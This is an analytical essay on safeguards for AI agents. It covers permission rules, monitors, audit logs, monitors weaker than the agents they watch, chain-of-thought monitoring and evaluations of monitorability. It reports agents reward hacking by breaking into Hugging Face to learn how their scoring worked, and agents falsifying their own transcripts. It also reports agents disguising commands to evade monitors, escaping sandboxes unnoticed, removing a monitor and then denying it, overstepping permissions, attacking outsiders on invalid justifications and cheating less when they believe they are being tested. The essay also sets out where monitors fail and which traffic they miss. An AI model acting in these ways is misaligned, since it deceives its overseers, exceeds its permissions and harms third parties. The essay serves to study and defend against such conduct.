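### People loosen the rules

Anthropic offered auto mode partly because hard limits are inconvenient. It considers sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The CaMeL researchers similarly admit that users of their system have to write and maintain its policies. Willison says that after two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud.

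Some intentions are also hard to write as rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that formal policy languages cannot express a rule such as "do not share sensitive data", because what counts as sensitive depends on the context. A language model could translate the instruction into precise rules for each task, but nobody can yet prove that the translation is right, so the software might enforce a mistaken rule every time.

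People loosen rules that get in their way. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had very broad permission rules by June 2026, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Even Willison, in a 2025 talk called *Living dangerously with Claude*, said he was getting "enormous value" from running agents with as few restrictions as possible.

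These figures are good evidence that people will avoid constant interruptions if they can, but weaker evidence against hard limits in general, because they describe settings that individuals control. A company can lock its employees' settings, and a sandbox that never asks for approval gives them no prompts to click through. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

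Anthropic also reports that users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read plans, so it may be better to involve people when there is a plan to review. A design like CaMeL's could ask for approval then, because it produces a complete plan before anything happens.

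Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company, and ordinary limits might have stopped at least two of them. In the first, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. A network restriction would have prevented that. In the second, a user asked for read-only access to billing and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A ban on granting that role would have prevented it. In the third, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software) and delete hundreds of GPUs' worth of training jobs. A rule could have restricted Claude to the user's own jobs, but an engineer who manages a whole cluster sometimes needs to stop other people's. The monitor was useful in all three cases because it could block the actions without anyone having foreseen them.

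### Harms without a hard limit

A chat assistant can explain how to make a poison without opening a file, using a tool or contacting a stranger. It only needs permission to answer the user, which can't be removed because answering is its job. The same is true of an assistant that wrongly tells an insurance officer that a policy covers burst pipes. To catch either answer, a control has to judge what the words mean.

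A permitted action can also contain harmful text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. With a fixed plan, an injection hidden in the calendar cannot change the recipient, but it can change the email's text.

The closest thing to a hard limit on text is to stop the model from writing freely. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer-service bot that can only pick from a fixed list of actions, such as linking to the customer's last order or pointing to the password settings. This prevents the bot from explaining how to make a poison, but also from answering most other questions.

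Harm can also build up from actions that are each permitted. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) cites data that leaks out a little at a time and settings that weaken gradually, and calls rules on single actions "necessary but not sufficient". A daily cap on refunds would deal with one simple version of this. Subtler patterns may need a system that looks for unusual behaviour, which would again produce misses and false alarms.

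### Putting rules above the monitor

Operators can divide the work by how clearly they can state each rule. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes a router that sends each of an agent's requests to one of two checks. Ordinary software handles requests that a clear policy covers, and a model judges those that depend on context or purpose. The router is also a weak point, because a request sent to the wrong check may get through.

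A safer arrangement is to apply the fixed rules first and have the monitor check only what they allow. The monitor can then block more, but it can never approve anything a rule forbids. Claude Code's permission rules work this way.

Anthropic calls the absolute blocks in auto mode's own policy "hard denies", and organisations can add more. They are weaker than the name suggests, because the monitor still has to recognise that an action belongs to a forbidden category. A cleverly worded request cannot win an exception, but the monitor may still miss a well-disguised leak, as it missed 5.7% of the artificial leaks in Anthropic's earlier test. An operator who knows exactly which addresses the agent may contact should therefore list them in a network rule.

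At the furniture shop, ordinary software could limit each case to one customer's orders, send refunds only to the original card, cap the daily refund total and hold any outgoing email if the recipient's address came from the body of a message. The monitor would then mainly have to check the content of the emails, for example whether one promises compensation the shop doesn't owe. Customers who write from a new address would have to wait for a member of staff.

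Good rules also make the monitor's alarms less reliable, because they leave fewer harmful actions for it to catch. If the rules stopped 80 of the 100 harmful actions in every million, the share of auto mode's alarms that are real would fall from 2% to 0.4%. If a person has to investigate each alarm, the shop would probably do better to run the monitor only on the kinds of action that its rules cannot sort into harmful and harmless.

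## What do audit logs and later review add?

If neither the rules nor the monitor stops the email to the stranger, the furniture shop has only its log to work from. If the log is detailed enough, staff can find out who received the data, which layers missed the attack and which other customers to warn.

### What a useful record holds

A reviewer should be able to trace an action back to its cause. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an auditable chain linking the source data, what the system retrieved and inferred, the decision, the action and its effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents. The table applies this chain to the shop's email, using invented entries.

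| Field | Entry | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Input and its source | Complaint from an outside address, with the full message | Shows that the instruction came from a stranger, not from staff |
| Model and instructions | Version of the agent's model and of the shop's instructions | Finds other cases the same version handled |
| Monitor policy and threshold | Policy 14, threshold 50 | Separates a bad rule from a bad judgment |
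| Each layer's verdict | Input check passed; rules allowed; monitor passed with a score of 41 | Shows which layers missed the case, and how narrowly |
| Action | Email sent at 14:06, with recipient and text | Shows what leaked |
| Approval | None requested | Shows whether a person had a chance to stop it |
| Can it be undone? | No | Tells staff to warn the customer |

The log should also record when a layer did not run. If the monitor times out and the system fails open, a log that records only alarms looks the same as if the monitor had checked the email and passed it.

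A version number is most useful if the operator can still run that version. The news site The Decoder reports that METR wants incident investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have done worse under other circumstances. Investigators can answer the first two questions from records, but the last usually requires new experiments on the same model.

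### From a record to a repair

An audit log records what has already happened, so it reduces harm only if somebody reads it and changes something. A chat company might find that one account has sent thirty requests that look harmless separately but add up to a weapons project, and close the account. It can also use cases its monitor missed to retrain a classifier or test the next one. Anthropic's 52 real oversteps, for example, came from recorded sessions.

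OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a repair. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of single actions. It then restored limited access.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to other machines under its user's name and tried to get into other employees' machines. That attempt failed, which is presumably part of why the rating was low. Replays are a good way to check a fix, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed the first time.

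### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it looks for misbehaviour among the coding agents its own staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, reviews the full record of each session, including the agent's inputs, commands and private reasoning. The system covered 99.9% of this traffic and sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. Most of the rest of the traffic came from local or custom-built setups.

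Across tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most one per 10,000 sessions, and none of the highest severity. Among other things, it caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributed this behaviour to the models being too eager to get around restrictions to finish the task, and said it had seen no sign of scheming.

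OpenAI also compared the monitor's alerts with employees' reports. The monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as cases nobody had reported. This is good evidence that the monitor finds more than employees do, but weaker evidence about what both miss.

Suppose staff reported 20 cases and the monitor had flagged all 20. If those cases were typical, the monitor's catch rate would very probably be at least 86%. But people report what they can see, such as a deleted file or a strange message, and these things are likely to be easy for a monitor to detect too. The monitor would still have flagged all 20 reported cases even if there were another 500 less visible ones that both it and staff had missed. The absence of top-level alerts has the same weakness, because a serious case that the monitor underrates or misses doesn't produce one.

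The most direct way to find what the monitor missed is for people to read a random sample of the sessions it passed, but misbehaviour is so rare that the sample would have to be very large. If the monitor missed 1,000 cases in 20 million sessions, as many as it caught, one session in 20,000 would contain a miss. Reviewers would need to read about 60,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Planting known bad cases among the real sessions to see how many the monitor catches requires far less reading, though planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

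The 99.9% also refers only to internal coding traffic. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking such a test.

### The alerts before the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw agents in training leaving messages for each other on a shared service for software packages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and to the agents' improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised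 that there was no need to stop the test.

On July 5, after the package service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders shut the service down, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes in. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise how significant the message board was, and testing resumed on July 7. Agents started a new board the next day and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI's next alert came on July 19.

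Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. The June alert is the most instructive because the tool flagged real misbehaviour and people correctly identified its source within the company, but they let the test continue. A monitor with a lower miss rate would not have changed that decision.

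Records from both companies then showed the connection. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation and had also found an OpenAI server's name in its records.

OpenAI has since run auto-review, the monitor from its Codex product, on records of the incident. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This suggests that the monitor would have been worth using, but flagging an action only helps if the system then blocks it or somebody responds.

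### How METR rebuilt the incident

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on over 70,000 messages and files from the message board and on about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents thought and did. The investigators could follow a plan from one agent to the next by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

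They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but believed that the scoring system would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR understands that OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

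Network logs alone could not have revealed this motive, and knowing it helps prevent a repeat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Removing broken tasks, which no monitor would do, would take away much of the reason to cheat.

The choice of records also affected what METR could learn. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set is useful for studying the attackers but cannot be used to tell how many agents saw the board and stayed out. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set. METR could then work out that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board had quickly joined in.

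To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimate that the set covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified the record of a command or its result. All the examples METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. METR's account is more specific, since it describes a command for which the transcript shows a different word from the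 one it should have returned.

The records were also far too long for the investigators to read. If each transcript had two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours per transcript and about 65 working years for all of them. METR instead used around $400,000 worth of computing on AI analysts, which made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to notice. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another described an agent's plainly deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making the deception clear. METR asked a further analyst to review the case, and that analyst replied that the previous one might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the board.

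The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the analysts had misled it. I trust the broad sequence of events more than the finer judgments about motive, because Hugging Face's investigation independently supports parts of that sequence.

Records that a company does not control offer another check. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

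### How long the harm runs

Review after the fact leaves a gap in which the agent can keep working:

time to stop = time to alert + time to decide + time to halt

OpenAI announced targets for the first two in August 2026. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. If the flag concerns a critical security boundary and the on-call teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the default from June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors.

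A failure in September showed why the mechanism for halting a run needs its own safeguards. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model got round a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. An alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

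By November, OpenAI had a central system for stopping jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself goes down. That would have made a large difference in September. But if the alert and the decision that come before the halt each take the full 30 minutes, halting accounts for about 1% of the total time.

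Review within an hour is fast enough to limit some kinds of harm. In July, the agents needed nearly 13 hours to get from their first foothold on one Hugging Face machine to control over several groups of machines, so a pause after an hour would have prevented much of the damage. An hour is too slow for the furniture shop, where a hijacked agent issuing an $80 refund every 20 seconds would pay out $14,400 in that time. A daily cap of $1,000 would limit the loss however long the review took.

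### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

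These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028.

The shop's support agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop would have to decide for itself how long to keep its logs. The Act's separate rules on reporting incidents may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in July, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out.

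Six months is a sensible minimum for keeping logs to investigate slow-moving problems. The agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving each other notes on May 12, 68 days before the alert on July 19. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the record of the earliest notes before the alert.

### Reasons to keep less

A full record of a conversation may contain medical questions, passwords and other people's letters. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Possible future use is a weak justification for storing every chat, particularly when almost all are harmless.

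Stored records also attract intruders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used them to regain administrator control of the package service.

A court can also order a company to keep records it planned to delete, so an operator can't guarantee that it will delete logs on schedule. In May 2025, in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The requirement to keep new chats ended in September of that year.

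Some business customers want the AI company to store none of their prompts or answers. A monitor can still check their traffic as it passes and block what it flags. But without stored text, nobody can later check whether an alarm was right, use a missed case to improve the classifier, or give a wrongly banned customer a proper appeal.

### Keeping the structure longer than the content

A common compromise is to delete the text early and keep the rest of the record. The shop might keep full messages for 30 days, and the times, version numbers, verdicts and actions for a year. It would also keep a hash of the deleted text, which is a short code computed from it. The same text always gives the same hash, so a different hash shows that the text has changed, even slightly.

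With this reduced log, the shop could still discover months later that nine emails in one week had gone to the same unfamiliar address, because the recipient hashes would match. If a customer produced an email and said the agent had sent it, the shop could check whether the text matched exactly. It could not judge whether an email the monitor had passed was harmful, or run a better monitor over old cases. To keep some of that ability, it could save the full text of flagged cases and of a small random sample of the others for longer.

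Hashing does not make short pieces of data anonymous. Someone who steals the log can hash a million known email addresses and look for matches. Mixing a key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The answers that agents worked out in ExploitGym were keyed hashes, and the test was still using its default seed.

Hashes can also reveal later changes to the log. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An intruder with full control could recompute the whole chain, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. This would have helped METR, which could not rule out changes to the message board because agents had gained administrator control of the service before OpenAI copied the data.

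A hash chain would not have exposed the 96 transcripts with false entries, because those entries were already false when the system first recorded them. To prevent false entries, the operator has to record each command and its result from outside the environment the agent can reach.

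## Can a monitor be relied on when the monitored model is stronger?

A monitor has to read almost everything the monitored model produces, so operators tend to choose a small, cheap one. Claude Code, for example, uses Sonnet 5 as its default monitor even when the agent runs on the more capable Fable 5. A weaker monitor may not understand everything it reads.

A monitor often doesn't need to be as capable as the model it monitors. It can see that a command sends a password file to a stranger without being able to plan a break-in itself. But if an agent hides a flaw in 500 lines of encryption code, finding the flaw may take nearly as much skill as planting it.

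When a monitor can't follow an action, it has to either pass it or stop it. Let q be the share of harmful actions it can't follow and g the share of harmless ones. For the actions it does follow, let m be its miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. If it passes whatever it can't follow,

miss rate = q + (1 − q) × m, and false-alarm rate = (1 − g) × f

If it stops whatever it can't follow,

miss rate = (1 − q) × m, and false-alarm rate = g + (1 − g) × f

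The table uses invented figures, with m at 5% and f at 0.4%.

| Monitored model | Misses if it passes them | False alarms if it passes them | Misses if it stops them | False alarms if it stops them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model (q = 20%, g = 10%) | 24% | 0.4% | 4% | 10.4% |
| Stronger model (q = 40%, g = 20%) | 43% | 0.3% | 3% | 20.3% |

The monitor is the same in both rows. It performs worse only because the monitored model has improved, and the operator can choose only whether to accept more misses or more false alarms.

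The monitor has one advantage against a complicated attack, because it gets several chances to detect it. If an attack takes six suspicious steps and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of missing each one, it misses all six only 1.6% of the time.

### A weaker monitor, a copy or the strongest model

An older or smaller model costs the least and has the longest record of use. Developers also have less reason to fear that it is hiding its aims, because it is less able to keep up a deception. The table shows its drawback. A cascade only partly helps, because the weak model still picks which cases a stronger one sees.

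A copy of the monitored model should be able to follow whatever the agent does. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. But if the agent wrongly believes that a command is harmless, a copy reading the same text may well believe it too. A copy is an even worse choice if the model has aims of its own, because the copy may share them. METR had a similar worry when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack that agents running on the same model had taken part in.

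The strongest model available is a good monitor for the furniture shop, which can run its agent on a mid-priced model and pay for a better one to check refunds. The developer of the world's strongest model has no stronger model to use. It can use a copy of its own model or a rival's model, which would mean showing a competitor its internal work. The rival's model may also make similar mistakes, since models' errors grow more alike as the models improve.

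Even a monitor that is stronger than the agent can do badly. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. According to Faisal's *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (2026), the monitor ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the agent on Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open model.

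Better evidence can make up for some of a monitor's lack of ability. In tests by Wu and colleagues, harm fell sharply when the same approving model received a report of what each command had changed. An operator should probably try providing such reports before paying for a stronger monitor.

### Reading actions and reading reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can read this reasoning along with the model's actions, or the actions alone, as Claude Code's monitor does.

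The agent's reasoning can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it, and it can expose bad work that looks good. Suppose the furniture shop asks its agent to forecast next month's returns, and the agent picks a number that makes its earlier advice look right. The spreadsheet would look normal, but the agent's reasoning may include why it chose that number.

A monitor that reads only actions has an advantage when the model's reasoning is innocent but its action is harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case. During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked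 even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

A monitor that accepted this reasoning might have let through an attack on outsiders that a monitor shown only the commands would have seen. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

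The two kinds of monitor therefore work best as separate layers that can each block an action, so that an excuse in the model's reasoning cannot outweigh a bad command.

### What the UK AI Security Institute measured

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) defines monitorability as how far monitors can catch a particular AI system. AISI has been tracking several properties that make a system monitorable. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main results.

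| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | about 6 minutes | about 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alert | under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a model AISI did not identify) |

The maths test matters because a monitor can read only the reasoning that a model writes down, so a model that needs less written working leaves less evidence. But the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra could plan 40 minutes of work breaking into an unfamiliar system without leaving evidence in its written reasoning. A maths problem is self-contained, whereas an agent breaking into such a system has to react to what it finds.

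AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test does not show how often they would do this in ordinary use.

In the sandbox test, the monitor read only the model's actions. Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it made an attempt. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the result is a poor guide to how often customers would see such an escape.

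The 45% figure depends on how often the model escapes as well as how often the monitor misses an escape, so it isn't the monitor's miss rate either. Suppose an older model escapes in 30% of its attempts, a newer one escapes in 90%, and the monitor misses half of the escapes in both cases. Unnoticed escapes would rise from 15% to 45% of attempts even though the monitor was no worse at spotting them. The real increase may come partly from models that are better at escaping and partly from escapes that are harder to detect, but an operator should worry about it whatever the cause.

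The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which would be expected if more steps give it more chances to catch them. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

AISI had expected some decline. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December results, that some of the properties are weakening faster than they anticipated.

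AI companies have reported similar changes in their own models. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a significant drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Some OpenAI agents had tried to alter their own records or weaken the monitoring of internal work, although they said so openly in their reasoning. In *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, Constantin (2026) mentions a GPT-6 Astra agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

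So far, agents have been fairly bad at hiding what they do. Recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in reasoning and logs, as Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*. He argues that companies should protect the systems that record and display this evidence as carefully as any other critical security system, since a record is of little use if the agent can change it.

### Models that recognise a test

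In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. This makes test results harder to trust, because a model may behave better when it thinks somebody is checking.

Anthropic's November system card for Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure. An AI investigator looks for signs of test awareness in the model's internal state, and a judge scores how much that awareness affected the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

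cheema objects that the card says little or nothing about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is fair. A model that notices a fake-looking file and asks about it is no great concern, but one that cheats only when it thinks nobody is testing it would be.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such an effect in one environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs normally and in 7% when told that it was in a test of its behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer whose tests are easy to recognise could underestimate cheating about fivefold.

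OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they had information that they were being monitored. If developers test a monitor on agents without that information, the monitor may have more reasoning to check in the test than it will in use.

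### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. Anthropic had previously rated the risk "very low", and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

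In October, three METR researchers reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

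The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing has an expiry date, because the next model will be more capable. The risk from a model that pursues its own aims can be written roughly as

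risk = a × c × s

The risk of catastrophe is a × c × s, where a is the chance that the model attempts something catastrophic, c is the chance that it could succeed if nothing stopped it, and s is the chance that every safeguard fails to stop it. With invented values of 1%, 5% and 50%, the risk is 0.025%. If a new model raises c to 50%, s has to fall to 5% to keep the risk the same. AISI's results suggest that, without better monitors, s is more likely to rise than fall.

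Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 the same "low" rating in November. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's review of the system card.

### Evidence that would justify relying on a monitor

The most direct test of a monitor is to plant records of known misbehaviour in live traffic. The behaviour in these records is already fixed, so it can't change if a model suspects a test, which avoids part of the test-awareness problem. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% would require the monitor to catch about 300 planted cases without missing any.

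That calculation accounts only for chance, but the choice of cases can affect the result far more. The monitor that AISI tested could look more than a hundred times better on one set of attacks than on another. Operators should therefore plant cases from several sources, including real incidents and attacks by people trying to beat the monitor, and publish a miss rate for each source.

Outside testers can find gaps that planted cases would miss. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026. They could read internal code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports their estimate that the system was set up to cover only 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as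 capable. The figure for OpenAI's internal Codex agents was 99.2%, but according to Constantin, a gap that staff had already noticed left about 10% of that traffic unmonitored from May to July.

Coverage limits what even a very good monitor can do:

share of harmful actions caught = coverage × (1 − miss rate)

A monitor with a 5% miss rate would catch 89% of harmful actions if it covered 94% of traffic, and 71% if it covered 75%, assuming harmful actions are spread evenly across the traffic. An agent that knew which traffic the monitor skipped could do much worse damage there.

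The testers also found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this. A second round of testing to check the patches would make the exercise much stronger evidence.

Testers need enough access to dispute the company's factual claims. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data about a different risk, AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

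Developers also need to repeat these tests for every new model, even if the monitor hasn't changed. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so an annual test could have missed two of the three.

Finally, the developer should write down how much its case for safety depends on the monitor. Anthropic makes this easier to see by dividing its argument into eight claims. Some are about the models themselves, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Monitoring matters most for two others. The first is that safeguards are "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. The second is that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model's severe misalignment is pervasive and unknown.

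monika_j and Hobbhahn would have outsiders working inside the company test claims about the monitoring itself, such as that it covers every internal use, that it would detect a rogue agent, and that the monitors can be trusted. The last is the hardest to establish when the monitor is a copy of the agent.

A written argument should also give the miss rate it assumes, the share of traffic it covers and the models it applies to. If it assumes a miss rate of 1% and planted cases show 10%, readers can work out how much of the case for safety still holds. The developer should say beforehand how it would respond, for example by removing the agent's network access until a better monitor is ready.
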